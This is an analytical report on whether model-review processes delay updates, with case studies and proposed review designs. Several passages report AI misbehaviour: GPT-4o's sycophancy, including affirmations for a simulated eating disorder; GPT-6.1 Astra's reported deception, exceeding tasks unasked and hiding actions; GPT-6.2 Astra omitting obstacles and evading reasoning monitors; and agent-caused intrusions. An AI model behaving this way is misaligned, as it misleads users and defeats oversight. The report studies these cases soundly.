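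Triggering a review also cost much more than a committee's paperwork. Bushnell and Wolfram cite an estimate that pollution controls on a new coal boiler cost 0.73 to 0.98 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a 500-megawatt plant running at 70% of capacity, that would be $22 million to $30 million a year, mostly for scrubbers. Owners who avoided modifications did so more to avoid installing scrubbers than to avoid the application. The EU's rule for high-risk AI systems already in use is a closer parallel than ordinary FDA review, because a significant design change can make an exempt system subject to the whole AI Act.

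Going without upgrades also harms a coal plant less than it harms many AI models. A plant that keeps its old turbine blades will burn roughly as much coal per unit of electricity next year as it does this year. The sepsis system in Kopanitsa's study became markedly less reliable within two years, although nobody had changed it. If review reduced updates to such a system as much as it reduced investment in coal plants, the harm could be considerably greater than the effects these studies found on the plants' fuel use or emissions.

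## Cases where updates came late, skipped review or went wrong

Case histories can sometimes explain why a particular company left a model unchanged or let a faulty update through, especially when the company has published its own account. The statistics on coal plants and medical devices only describe how owners behave on average.

### House prices at Zillow

In 2018 the property website Zillow started Zillow Offers, which bought, renovated and resold homes. It relied on the Zestimate, an algorithm that estimates what a home will sell for. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot* reports that the business had some success until 2021, when the market became more volatile and the model failed to adjust. In the last quarter of that year Zillow lost an average of $25,000 on each home it sold. The article also mentions a write-down of $881 million, but the newspaper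 headline it cites gives that figure as the business's loss for all of 2021.

The article calls this "algorithmic inertia", meaning that an organisation uses a model to follow changing conditions but the model doesn't keep up. That could easily produce a loss of the reported size. If Zillow expects to hold a $350,000 home for four months, a model that has learned to predict price rises of 2% a month will predict a gain of about $29,000. If Zillow includes that gain in its offer and prices then stay flat, it loses the $29,000.

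But Zillow could lose almost as much with a perfectly up-to-date model. Suppose the model's estimates are $30,000 too high for half of all homes and $30,000 too low for the other half, so they are right on average. Owners usually know their homes better than an algorithm does. If 90% of them accept when the offer is too high and only 10% when it is too low, Zillow overpays by an average of $24,000 on the homes it buys. Retraining every week wouldn't help unless it made the individual estimates more accurate.

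When Zillow closed the business in November 2021, its chief executive, Rich Barton, gave another reason, saying that house prices had proved much harder to predict than the company had expected. If nobody could have forecast prices several months ahead, a newer model would have failed too. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had raised offers above the algorithm's prices to buy more homes. If they did, some of the loss came from those increases rather than from the model.

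Zillow could have told some of these explanations apart by checking the homes it made offers on but didn't buy. A stale model would have overvalued those homes too, but if Zillow lost money because owners knew more about their homes than it did, the model would have undervalued them on average. Zillow Offers is a plausible example of harm from a stale model, but none of the explanations involves an approval process, so it isn't evidence that review made the model stale.

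### Mortgage ratings at Moody's

The same article describes a better-documented failure at Moody's, a credit rating agency. In 2000 Moody's developed M3 Prime, a model that estimated the losses on pools of mortgages. An analyst used the results to recommend a rating, and a committee then decided the rating.

The model was built on the assumption that lenders' new technology was helping them judge borrowers more accurately, but lenders were lowering their standards and asking for less documentation. The model also relied heavily on borrowers' credit scores, which became less informative as people found ways to inflate them. By 2008 Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage-backed securities it had rated AAA, its top grade. In 2017 it agreed to pay nearly $864 million to settle government allegations about its inflated ratings.

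Moody's updated its model in 2006 by introducing M3 Subprime for loans to riskier borrowers, but it estimated losses on those loans by extrapolating from loans to safer borrowers. According to its chief credit officer, the company wanted the model to be more efficient, more profitable, cheaper and more versatile. More frequent updates of this kind would have repeated the mistake.

Committees didn't correct the model either. When its results looked wrong, members of the rating committees adjusted them with improvised rules, which differed from one committee to another. A managing director who sat on a senior credit committee told a federal inquiry that the committee never discussed falling lending standards, although it would have been expected to deal with them. This resembles the problem at the invented payment company, whose committee considers proposals for new models but has no reason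 to discuss the current one.

The inquiry interviewed executives under oath, so its account is more reliable than most. It gives no sign that anyone prepared a better model and gave up because approval was too slow. MIT Sloan Management Review mentions that rebuilding a model can be very expensive, but that is a development cost, not a review cost. Moody's was also trying to win more business in a fast-growing market, which gave it a reason not to look for faults in the model.

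### CrowdStrike's content update

The security company CrowdStrike had two ways to change Falcon, the program it runs on customers' computers to detect attacks. New capabilities went through its standard development and testing. One such capability was a template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* explains that the template went through the full process and arrived in February 2024 with a new version of Falcon.

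CrowdStrike released individual uses of the template, which tell the program what to look for, by a faster route, as configuration files called "Rapid Response Content". According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024), the company released one such update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 "as part of regular operations", to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The update crashed Windows. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that it affected more than 8 million machines, many of which got stuck restarting. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online ten days later.

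On the faster route, software called the Content Validator checked each file, but it had a bug and passed a faulty one. The fault made Falcon try to read past the end of the data it had been given. According to a news item on finanzen.at's *CrowdStrike Aktie* page, CrowdStrike had released three similar updates in April without trouble. Those successes were weak evidence of safety, because even if each update had a one-in-ten chance of causing a crash, three in a row would succeed 73% of the time.

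The gap in review arose because CrowdStrike decided how to test a change by whether it was code or content, even though content could also crash a computer. The payment company's committee has a similar gap, since it reviews retrained models but not analysts' rules that block purchases.

CrowdStrike promised to release future content in stages and to give customers more control over when they received it. A staged release would have helped a great deal because this failure was immediate and obvious. If the company had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million.

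The incident reports don't show whether CrowdStrike created the faster route because full testing was too slow. They describe how the faulty file got through but don't compare how much work each route required. Speed surely mattered, because attackers invent new techniques faster than a company can build and distribute new versions of a program. But a security company might want a quick route for content even if a full review took only a day, for instance to avoid asking customers to install a new version each time. Showing that review burden was responsible would require evidence such as engineers moving changes from the slow route to the fast one when testing became more demanding.

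### The change to Grok's instructions

A change can skip review even when a review process covers it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on the social network X. The model's weights hadn't changed, but xAI said in a public statement that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process for such changes.

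xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from altering them without review, and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock. The second promise implies that employees had previously been able to make such changes alone. The company therefore had a review rule but didn't fully enforce it in software. *The Visible Ops Handbook* would treat this as a failure of change control, however light or heavy the review was supposed to be.

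The statement didn't explain why the person avoided review. They may have been impatient with a slow process, or they may have expected reviewers to refuse the change. The second reason seems more likely for a change that made a chatbot repeat a political claim, and if so, a faster review would not have prevented it. Requiring a colleague's approval might have prevented it, and could take only a few minutes.

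### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that went through review but still made the model noticeably more sycophantic. After the update was released on 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The way OpenAI trained the update caused the problem. In this kind of training, a scoring system rates the model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on the forum of the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the update combined several changes, including a new score based on users' feedback, that together weakened the main score. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that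 OpenAI had given too much weight to immediate "thumbs up" ratings.

Changing the weights given to different measures can change which answer scores higher overall. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 on the main measure and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the main measure and 9 with users.

| Weight on main score, weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
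|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 60%, 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

With the first set of weights, training favours honesty. With the second it favours flattery, although neither answer has changed.

Before its release, the update did well on a standard set of tests and in a limited A/B test, in which some users received the new version and others kept the old one. Expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour "felt slightly off". OpenAI released the update and later acknowledged that it had not given the testers' concerns enough weight.

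The decision to favor numerical test results over an impression is understandable, but the A/B test had the same weakness as the user-feedback score. People tend to like flattery when they receive it, so a test of whether users liked the new version could easily count the fault as an improvement. One of the approval rules in Sun and colleagues' simulations failed in a similar way.

OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April and finished for free users by the next day. The harm in those few days is hard to measure, and OpenAI gave no count of people who came to harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a rare bad reply could have reached many of them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who tested the model by pretending to have an eating disorder and asking for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied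 them, which would have been dangerous to someone who was ill.

Afterwards the company said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and it added an "alpha" phase in which some users try a model early. Letting testers' concerns stop a release addresses the actual mistake, because testers had already warned of the problem. The alpha phase will delay every update, and it would have caught this problem only if the users in it had complained about the flattery.

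Nothing suggests that a burdensome review caused this failure. But OpenAI combined several changes in one release, which made it harder to tell which one was at fault. According to Willison (2025), a software developer, ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. It had launched about a year earlier, so a major update came roughly every ten weeks. OpenAI might have combined changes because each release took so much work to approve, or because training once is cheaper than training several times.

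Restoring the earlier version was a good remedy because OpenAI had replaced it only days before, and the world had hardly changed since. If OpenAI had noticed the fault after a year, it would have had to choose between keeping a sycophantic model and restoring an outdated one.

### OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026 two leading AI companies held back models that they did not consider safe enough. One was OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the newer model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that tests had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked for without checking first. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the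 model did not tell people about some of the actions it had taken or failed to take.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and keeping it from getting lazy and giving up at obstacles. An update that improves one may worsen the other. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected Astra to be much better at working without human help.

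The decision to hold back the new version left customers with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did not withdraw. Kobie points out that the new version would no longer arrive to fix the old one's flaws. The hold did not cover the whole GPT-6.1 series. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, was already on sale, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares a later model with it.

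OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work and cost less than a third as much to run. Those figures roughly indicate what customers lacked in the autumn, although GPT-6.1 Astra might have offered a smaller improvement.

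It is much less clear that they lost any safety. OpenAI's agents had caused real incidents by then, including break-ins at an Australian health statistics site and at US government websites. Kobie doesn't say which models were involved, and one of the incidents in the report, an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, happened in the summer, before GPT-6 Astra's release. An update that was more deceptive and more inclined to exceed its instructions would presumably have made such incidents more likely.

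Even the eventual replacement wasn't clearly safer than the old model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's published safety report, in which GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly for failing to report accurately, so the new model may have been much better in this respect, or OpenAI may have become more willing to accept the fault. Scores for all three versions on the same tests would help show which.

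Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* generally welcomed the hold. Fazl Barez of Oxford University said such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared OpenAI to a carmaker, saying nobody would expect one to sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail.

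The comparison is persuasive if the buyer can do without a new car, but a buyer who already has an older car should also want to know how often the older car's brakes fail. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the available evidence suggests that the older model was the safer choice, so the hold probably reduced net risk. It might not have if the older model had contained a serious fault that only the new one fixed. Baronchelli also noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

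### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced several delays at once on 30 November 2026, and news reports sometimes ran them together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by the company's chief executive, argues that AI developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely, though not to stop. The delays affect different stages of a model's life:

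- **Training:** Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- **General release:** It had recently paused the release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests. This pushed back some launches.
- **Internal use:** It had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

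The pause on general release is the closest of the three to a review holding up an update. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Postponing pretraining makes customers wait longer for a future model rather than withholding one that already exists, and continuing smaller-scale research should recover some of the lost time.

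The pretraining delay did not stop Anthropic from maintaining the models already on sale. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, found nothing in the essay to suggest that the company would withdraw or alter them. The newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, were only three weeks old. Better classifiers could in principle protect older models as well as new ones, so the work that delayed the next model may have produced updates for existing ones. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and related work, after moving dozens earlier.

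Amodei called the delays to release and internal use costly, but neither the essay nor the news reports describe any harm from customers continuing to use older models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% after the announcement. Investors may have had other reasons, but a publicised delay is evidently not always bad for business.

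OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back because they had found something they considered inadequate, and neither blamed paperwork or the cost of a review. These holds show that review can keep a newer model from users, but not that the burden of review discourages teams from preparing one. OpenAI had another version ready within weeks.

### Federal review under Executive Order 14409

US policy could delay a model's release even when nobody has found a fault. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, developers can submit models for a federal review of up to 30 days. The review is voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. As of 13 October, the administration had not published the framework for these reviews, and it was unclear which models the framework covered.

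If the 30-day review applies only to a new generation of models, a developer might go through it once or twice a year. If it also applies to retrained versions, new instructions and new safety filters, it could delay every repair. OpenAI planned or released three versions of Astra within about two and a half months, so a month-long review would take up much of the time between versions. If developers can decide what counts as a new model, they will have a reason to describe large changes as small ones.

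As a rough estimate from the earlier cost model, the thirty-day federal review would add about 4.3 to weekly net risk, one for each week of delay, if the team kept to the same schedule. If internal review is light and a bad update does harm of 100, bad updates account for only about 1.3 of weekly harm, so the federal review would raise net risk even if it caught every fault. If a bad update does harm of 1,000, the figure is about 4.9, and a perfect federal review would slightly lower net risk. These results depend on how fast the AI model ages. If it aged a tenth as fast, the wait would add only about 0.4.

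OpenAI began replacing its sycophantic model three days after release. If a framework required developers to get a new review before restoring a version that had already passed, harm like this would last a month instead of a few days.

It is not known whether the order has kept any existing model out of date. To check, an outside researcher would need to know when each developer submitted a model, how long the government took, and whether the developer had a finished update waiting. Nobody outside could do this, because even the framework is unpublished.

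### Which cases become public

| Case | Review that applied | Reported harm | Did review burden cause the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers | Unclear | $881 million loss in 2021, with several possible causes | No evidence |
| Moody's | Committees approved ratings | 83% of AAA mortgage securities downgraded | No evidence |
| CrowdStrike | Automated check with a bug | More than 8 million computers crashed | Possible, but not shown |
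| Grok | Someone got around it | Unprompted political claims | Not shown |
| GPT-4o | Tests, user trial and expert testers | Sycophantic replies for a few days | No evidence |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety tests, which it failed | None reported from keeping GPT-6 Astra | Review stopped it because of a fault |
| Anthropic's release pause | Internal standard for misuse filters | None reported from keeping older models | Review delayed it because of a fault |
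| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary federal review | None reported | Unknown |

None of these cases shows the full sequence in which a burdensome review discourages an update, the model goes out of date and people are harmed. Such a case would be unlikely to become public, so the lack of one here is limited evidence that the sequence doesn't occur.

CrowdStrike's failure happened at a known minute and stopped computers around the world. The company published a preliminary review five days later and a full analysis within three weeks. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update a week after releasing it. A model that declines slowly has no single moment of failure. The assumptions in Moody's model, for example, became less accurate over several years, and it took a financial crisis and a federal inquiry to expose the problem.

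Known cases can be badly misleading if sudden failures become public more often than slow declines. Imagine 1,000 deployed models, of which 20 fail suddenly after an update and 200 slowly become harmful through age. If 15 of the sudden failures and five of the slow declines become public, three-quarters of the known cases will involve a bad update, though only about one in eleven of the harmful models failed that way. A committee that learned from the public cases would tighten its review of updates and pay little attention to old models.

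The slow declines that become public are also unusually severe. The Zillow and Moody's cases attracted attention because they were linked to losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, but a typical stale model might do very little damage. So staleness probably causes harm more often than the public cases suggest, but less harm each time.

Companies also choose which delays to announce. OpenAI and Anthropic could present theirs as evidence of responsibility. A bank that skips four retrainings because staff avoid the paperwork has nothing to gain by announcing it, and may not even recognize the delay as a decision.

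## Review designs that keep updates moving

A bank whose staff skip retrainings to avoid the paperwork could redesign its review rather than abolish it. In the earlier cost model, review affects net risk through its cost to the team (K), the delay it adds (D) and the share of bad updates it catches (q). Most proposed designs lower K or D, but there is much less evidence on how they affect q.

### Matching the review to the risk

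Saving full reviews for the changes most likely to do serious harm would reduce the average work per update. In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society proposes this for general-purpose models. An update that expands capabilities, adds a feature or brings a model to a new platform would trigger a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none. The Future Society also wants to encourage safety improvements but doesn't explain how. A company might do so by reviewing them first.

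Suppose a company releases 40 updates a year. Four are major, and each has a one-in-four chance of a fault that would do $1 million of harm. The other 36 are minor and together average one fault a year, which would do $50,000 of harm. As in the earlier model, a full review costs $40,000 and catches 90% of faults, while a light review costs $2,000 and catches half.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost of reviews | Expected harm from missed faults |
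|---|---|---|
| Full review of every update | $1,600,000 | $105,000 |
| Full review of major updates, light review of minor ones | $232,000 | $125,000 |
| The same, with one major update labelled as minor | $194,000 | $225,000 |

Relaxing the review of all 36 minor updates adds $20,000 of expected harm, but mislabelling a single major update as minor adds $100,000. The design therefore depends heavily on accurate labels, but the team that wants to release an update often chooses its label. Even honest teams can choose the wrong one. The GPT-4o update that flattered users could have passed as a minor improvement, and CrowdStrike's faulty file would have looked like a safety enhancement.

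A company could discourage deliberate mislabelling by auditing one minor update in ten and barring any team it catches from the light route for a year. Mislabelling one update saves a team $38,000, but losing the light route would cost it about $1.4 million, so even a one-in-ten chance of being caught should deter it.

Splitting a large change into small ones is harder to catch, because each small change may be labeled correctly. Suppose an update needs a full assessment if it raises a model's score on a test of hacking skill by more than five points. A developer could gain ten points without triggering an assessment by making five releases that each add two. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes comparing each version with the last one that completed the full process. The third release would then be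 six points above that version and would trigger an assessment. China's rule for medical AI similarly measures changes in performance from the last registration. But these comparisons only catch changes that the test measures. Five releases that each gave a chatbot access to another of a user's accounts might not change its hacking score.

The design also assumes that a full review catches more than a light one. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts this for the most capable models. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so Westover expects auditors under commercial pressure to approve dangerous models. In that case a company would pay for 20 times as much review and catch few additional problems.

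### Colleagues and automated tests

DORA recommends peer review for individual changes. A developer submits a change, automated tests run on it, and a colleague reads and approves it in the same system, which keeps a record. This satisfies the common regulatory requirement that nobody approves their own changes. The change advisory board helps teams coordinate, improves the process and decides when speed is worth some business risk, but no longer inspects details. Changes that look risky still get extra scrutiny.

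For the payment company's fraud model, the automated tests might score the candidate on recent payments, compare how often it declines payments from different groups of customers, and check that it still catches a fixed set of known frauds. Another test could stop the retraining if the new data recorded every purchase at midnight, as in the earlier example of a broken feed.

Peer review can cut the wait from weeks to hours and make each submission less work. Its effect on safety is less certain, since DORA's surveys were too crude to show whether outside approval prevents failures. Tests find only the faults that somebody thought to look for, and a colleague may share the author's assumptions. If everyone on the team believes that a blocked purchase was harmless if nobody disputed it, none of them will object to training data that records it that way, but an outsider might.

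Too many tests can also make people ignore the results, as happened at OANDA. If a company runs 20 independent tests and each wrongly fails a good update 1% of the time, about 18% of good updates will fail at least one. Rerunning each failed test on fresh data would reduce this to about 0.2%, but would let through more updates with small faults.

### Notification in place of approval

The US government recently replaced prior approval with notification for changes to the cloud services it uses. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, sets the security requirements for these services. Providers used to need an agency official's approval for most significant changes to an authorised service. In 2023 the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained that each request took 4 to 12 months.

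FedRAMP (2025) agrees that a few overburdened agency security teams held up changes for the whole government. It also admits that its requirements had effectively forced providers to build separate government versions of their services, which were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorised in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years was a government version. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls the need for permission one of the largest incentives to build these separate versions.

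This is some of the most direct evidence that review can leave users with inferior software. But it comes from an agency defending its reforms and an industry that wanted them, and getting changes approved was only one of the burdens on providers.

The new rules, set out in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), sort changes into four types:

| Type | Example | What the provider must do |
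|---|---|---|
| Routine | Normal fixes and improvements in a regular development cycle | Nothing beyond its usual procedures |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing agencies' data to new services | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that trains on agencies' data | Notify customers 30 business days before starting, send final plans 10 business days before, and report again afterwards |
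| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different security class | Get a new assessment |

Each notice must explain how the provider classified the change, describe the effect on customers and name the person who approved it. Providers must also keep records for FedRAMP to audit. If a provider breaks the rules, FedRAMP can require prior approval as part of a formal corrective plan, which gives providers a reason to label their changes honestly.

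FedRAMP's final rules dropped some safeguards that were in its draft of April 2025. The draft required providers to choose the most serious type of change that was likely to apply, and to get an outside assessor's agreement before making any transformative change. Under the final rules, a provider first asks whether a change is routine, and only then whether it is transformative, and the rules only recommend an outside assessment. Losing these safeguards matters because the categories are hard to apply. In *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, FedRAMP asked the public whether reasonable people would interpret "major component or functionality" consistently.

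Notification saves the most time on adaptive changes. A transformative change still involves six weeks' notice, which is longer than the 35 days the payment company spends on committee review, although a provider can do some of its planning during the notice period.

It is too early to know whether the new rules work. FedRAMP opened the process to all providers in February 2026 and hoped that most providers with older certifications would adopt it by the end of the year. It becomes compulsory in 2027. According to FedRAMP's *Rev5 Balance Improvement Releases*, a provider that wanted to switch early needed the agreement of every agency using its service. If ten agencies each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all ten would agree only about 35% of the time. The programme's newer certification route had authorised at most nine services in its second pilot phase by late April, according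 to FedRAMP (2026). No published figures seem to compare delays or security incidents before and after the change.

Notices that arrive after a change have a particular drawback for AI, because an agency's staff could be getting answers from a new model for up to two weeks before the agency learns that the provider added it. If the agency had built its own tool around the old model's answers, it would have had no chance to test the tool with the new model first. The 2025 draft encouraged providers to make transformative changes opt-in, but the final rules don't. Notices can also go unread. An agency that uses 50 services and gets one notice a month from each receives 600 a year.

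### Staged rollout and rollback

A staged rollout tests an update on real users while limiting how many it can hurt. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day with a 2% error rate, and a faulty update raises it to 3%. The update would cause 100 extra errors a day if it were released to everyone, but five if it were released to 5% of users.

But the company also has to notice the fault. It needs about 3,800 labelled cases from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Collecting them takes about eight days if each version supplies 500 a day. The next table gives figures for other faults, on the same assumptions.

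| Change in error rate | Labelled cases needed per version | Time at 500 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 130 | Less than a day |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 | 8 days |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 47 days |
| 2% to 2.2% | 81,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 13 years |

A staged rollout is therefore good at catching large, common faults, such as CrowdStrike's, but almost useless against rare ones. Even if none of 3,800 users has a serious accident, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,300. The company can save some time by comparing the new version with everyone still on the old one. Because that group is much larger, the company needs only around 2,000 cases from the new version to detect a rise from 2% to 3%.

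These times exclude any wait for labels. If a hospital takes 30 days to learn whether a prediction was correct, it needs 38 days to detect the same rise. A team that widens the release on schedule, before the labels arrive, relies on faster signs such as crashes, complaints or a jump in alarms. Checking the results every day also makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten checks of the accumulating data raise the overall chance to about 19%, so the team needs a stricter threshold for each check.

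Rolling back to the previous version limits the harm once the team knows about a fault. This works best if the company decides in advance what will trigger a rollback and lets the staff on duty act without a new approval. In a 2025 draft, FedRAMP told providers to delay or reverse a change if it raised risk above a documented threshold, but the final notification rules have no equivalent. The old version may be out of date by the time it is needed, but if the team keeps it running in the background, they can check how well it performs now before switching back.

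### Deadlines and emergency paths

A deadline for reviewers limits D directly. At the start of the 2025 fiscal year, FedRAMP had nearly 90 services waiting for authorisation, a process that took more than a year, and it had planned to complete 50. It then moved nearly all its staff to the backlog, which delayed other work. It also stopped trying to eliminate every risk and instead checked that agencies had the information to make their own decisions. By the end of the year it had authorised 131 services and cut its final review to under 30 days. These were first approvals rather than updates, and FedRAMP doesn't report whether the quicker reviews missed more faults.

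What happens when reviewers miss a deadline matters as much as how long the deadline is. Automatic approval means an overloaded committee will let through updates that nobody has read, while automatic rejection keeps the old model in use, so the deadline achieves nothing. A compromise is to start a staged rollout to 1% of users while the review continues.

Deadlines can also leave too little time for testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to OpenAI's o1-mini for 12 days and o1-preview for six in 2024, and to an early version of GPT-4.5 for seven days in 2025. If testing found half of the remaining faults every five days, about 44% of the faults would remain after six days.

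Some repairs can't wait for review. FedRAMP lets a provider make even a transformative change during an emergency, as long as it supplies the usual notices and assessment afterwards. Teams may start calling ordinary updates emergencies, especially if the normal route takes five weeks and the emergency route takes an afternoon. DORA recommends making the normal process fast and reliable enough for emergencies too. A company that can't do that could track the share of updates using the emergency route, and let each emergency approval lapse unless a full review confirms it.

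### When a minimum wait is worth its cost

In November 2026 several people proposed a minimum wait before AI companies could use their newest models, the opposite of a deadline. Under annawang's proposal, a developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The hash would stop the developer from testing one version and using another.

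The wait would apply even to internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that a model used only internally is still a risk because staff can misuse it, it may act against the company's intentions, and thieves may steal it. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, but only to respond to a specific incident, such as a harmful model that the new version could counter. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or cancel the exception.

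Amodei proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve future ones, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they aren't independent.

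Lifland welcomes the delay and would prefer a longer one, because it leaves more time to make AI safe. For a fraud model or a hospital alarm, delay is mostly harmful. Still, Gould and Bostock's explanation for the modest effect applies to ordinary updates too. People keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind, so waiting does little harm if successive versions are similar.

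Delaying an update for another day of testing is worthwhile as long as that day of testing prevents more harm than another day of the old model causes. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of a fault that would do $1 million of harm, and testing finds half of any remaining faults every five days. The first day of testing then reduces expected harm by about $13,000, and each later day reduces it by less.

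| Harm from each day's delay | Best wait |
|---|---|
| $500 | 24 days |
| $2,000 | 14 days |
| $7,000 | 5 days |
| $14,000 or more | None |

A uniform waiting rule can therefore do more harm than it prevents. If each day of delay causes $14,000 of harm, a compulsory 14-day wait causes $196,000 of harm to prevent about $86,000. The wait prevents harm only if someone uses the time to look for faults.

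*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* derives a similar rule for when to release a superintelligent system. Waiting helps if the yearly relative increase in the chance of success is greater than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. For example, if a year of research would raise the chance of a safe release from 80% to 84%, a relative increase of 5%, waiting is worthwhile only if that risk is below about 5%.

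People disagree about who should use the model during the wait. annawang would restrict it to safety testing. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require developers to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. Millions of users would probably find faults that a small team of testers missed, but they would also be exposed to those faults. Private testing seems safer for a model that could help someone build a weapon, while public use could reveal more in the same time if the model's likely faults are common and easy to reverse. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back only the public release while development and internal use continue.

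Holloran's *Dependency Cooldowns* explains that package managers, which download ready-made code for developers, can already enforce a minimum wait by refusing versions that are only hours old. The wait gives other people time to discover malicious code, but it would be much less useful if everyone waited equally long and nobody inspected the new versions first.

### Reviewing the model already in use

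None of these designs helps if a team never proposes an update. Approvals that expire address this by requiring the team to get permission to keep using the old model too. FedRAMP offered 12-month authorisations to services that passed the first phase of a pilot in 2025 (FedRAMP, 2025), but it has not reported how expiry affected providers' behaviour.

The cost model shows why expiring approvals could work. In the earlier example where the harm from an ageing model levelled off, a team under heavy review froze its model when a bad update would do harm of 100. Each update cost 41 (40 for the review and 1 in expected harm) and could prevent at most 13.7 in harm from staleness. If the approval expires after a year and renewing it also costs 40, the team has to go through a review either way. Updating then costs only 1 more than keeping the old model, so the team updates.

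Expiry dates work only if renewing a model is as demanding as approving a new one. If reviewers renew old models with just a signature, keeping a model unchanged again becomes easier than updating it. Expiry can also do harm if no replacement is ready, since a hospital might have to switch off an ageing sepsis alarm that is still better than none. A safer rule would let the hospital keep the alarm for a short period with closer monitoring. The workload can also be large. A bank with 300 models and yearly expiry would have about six renewals a week.

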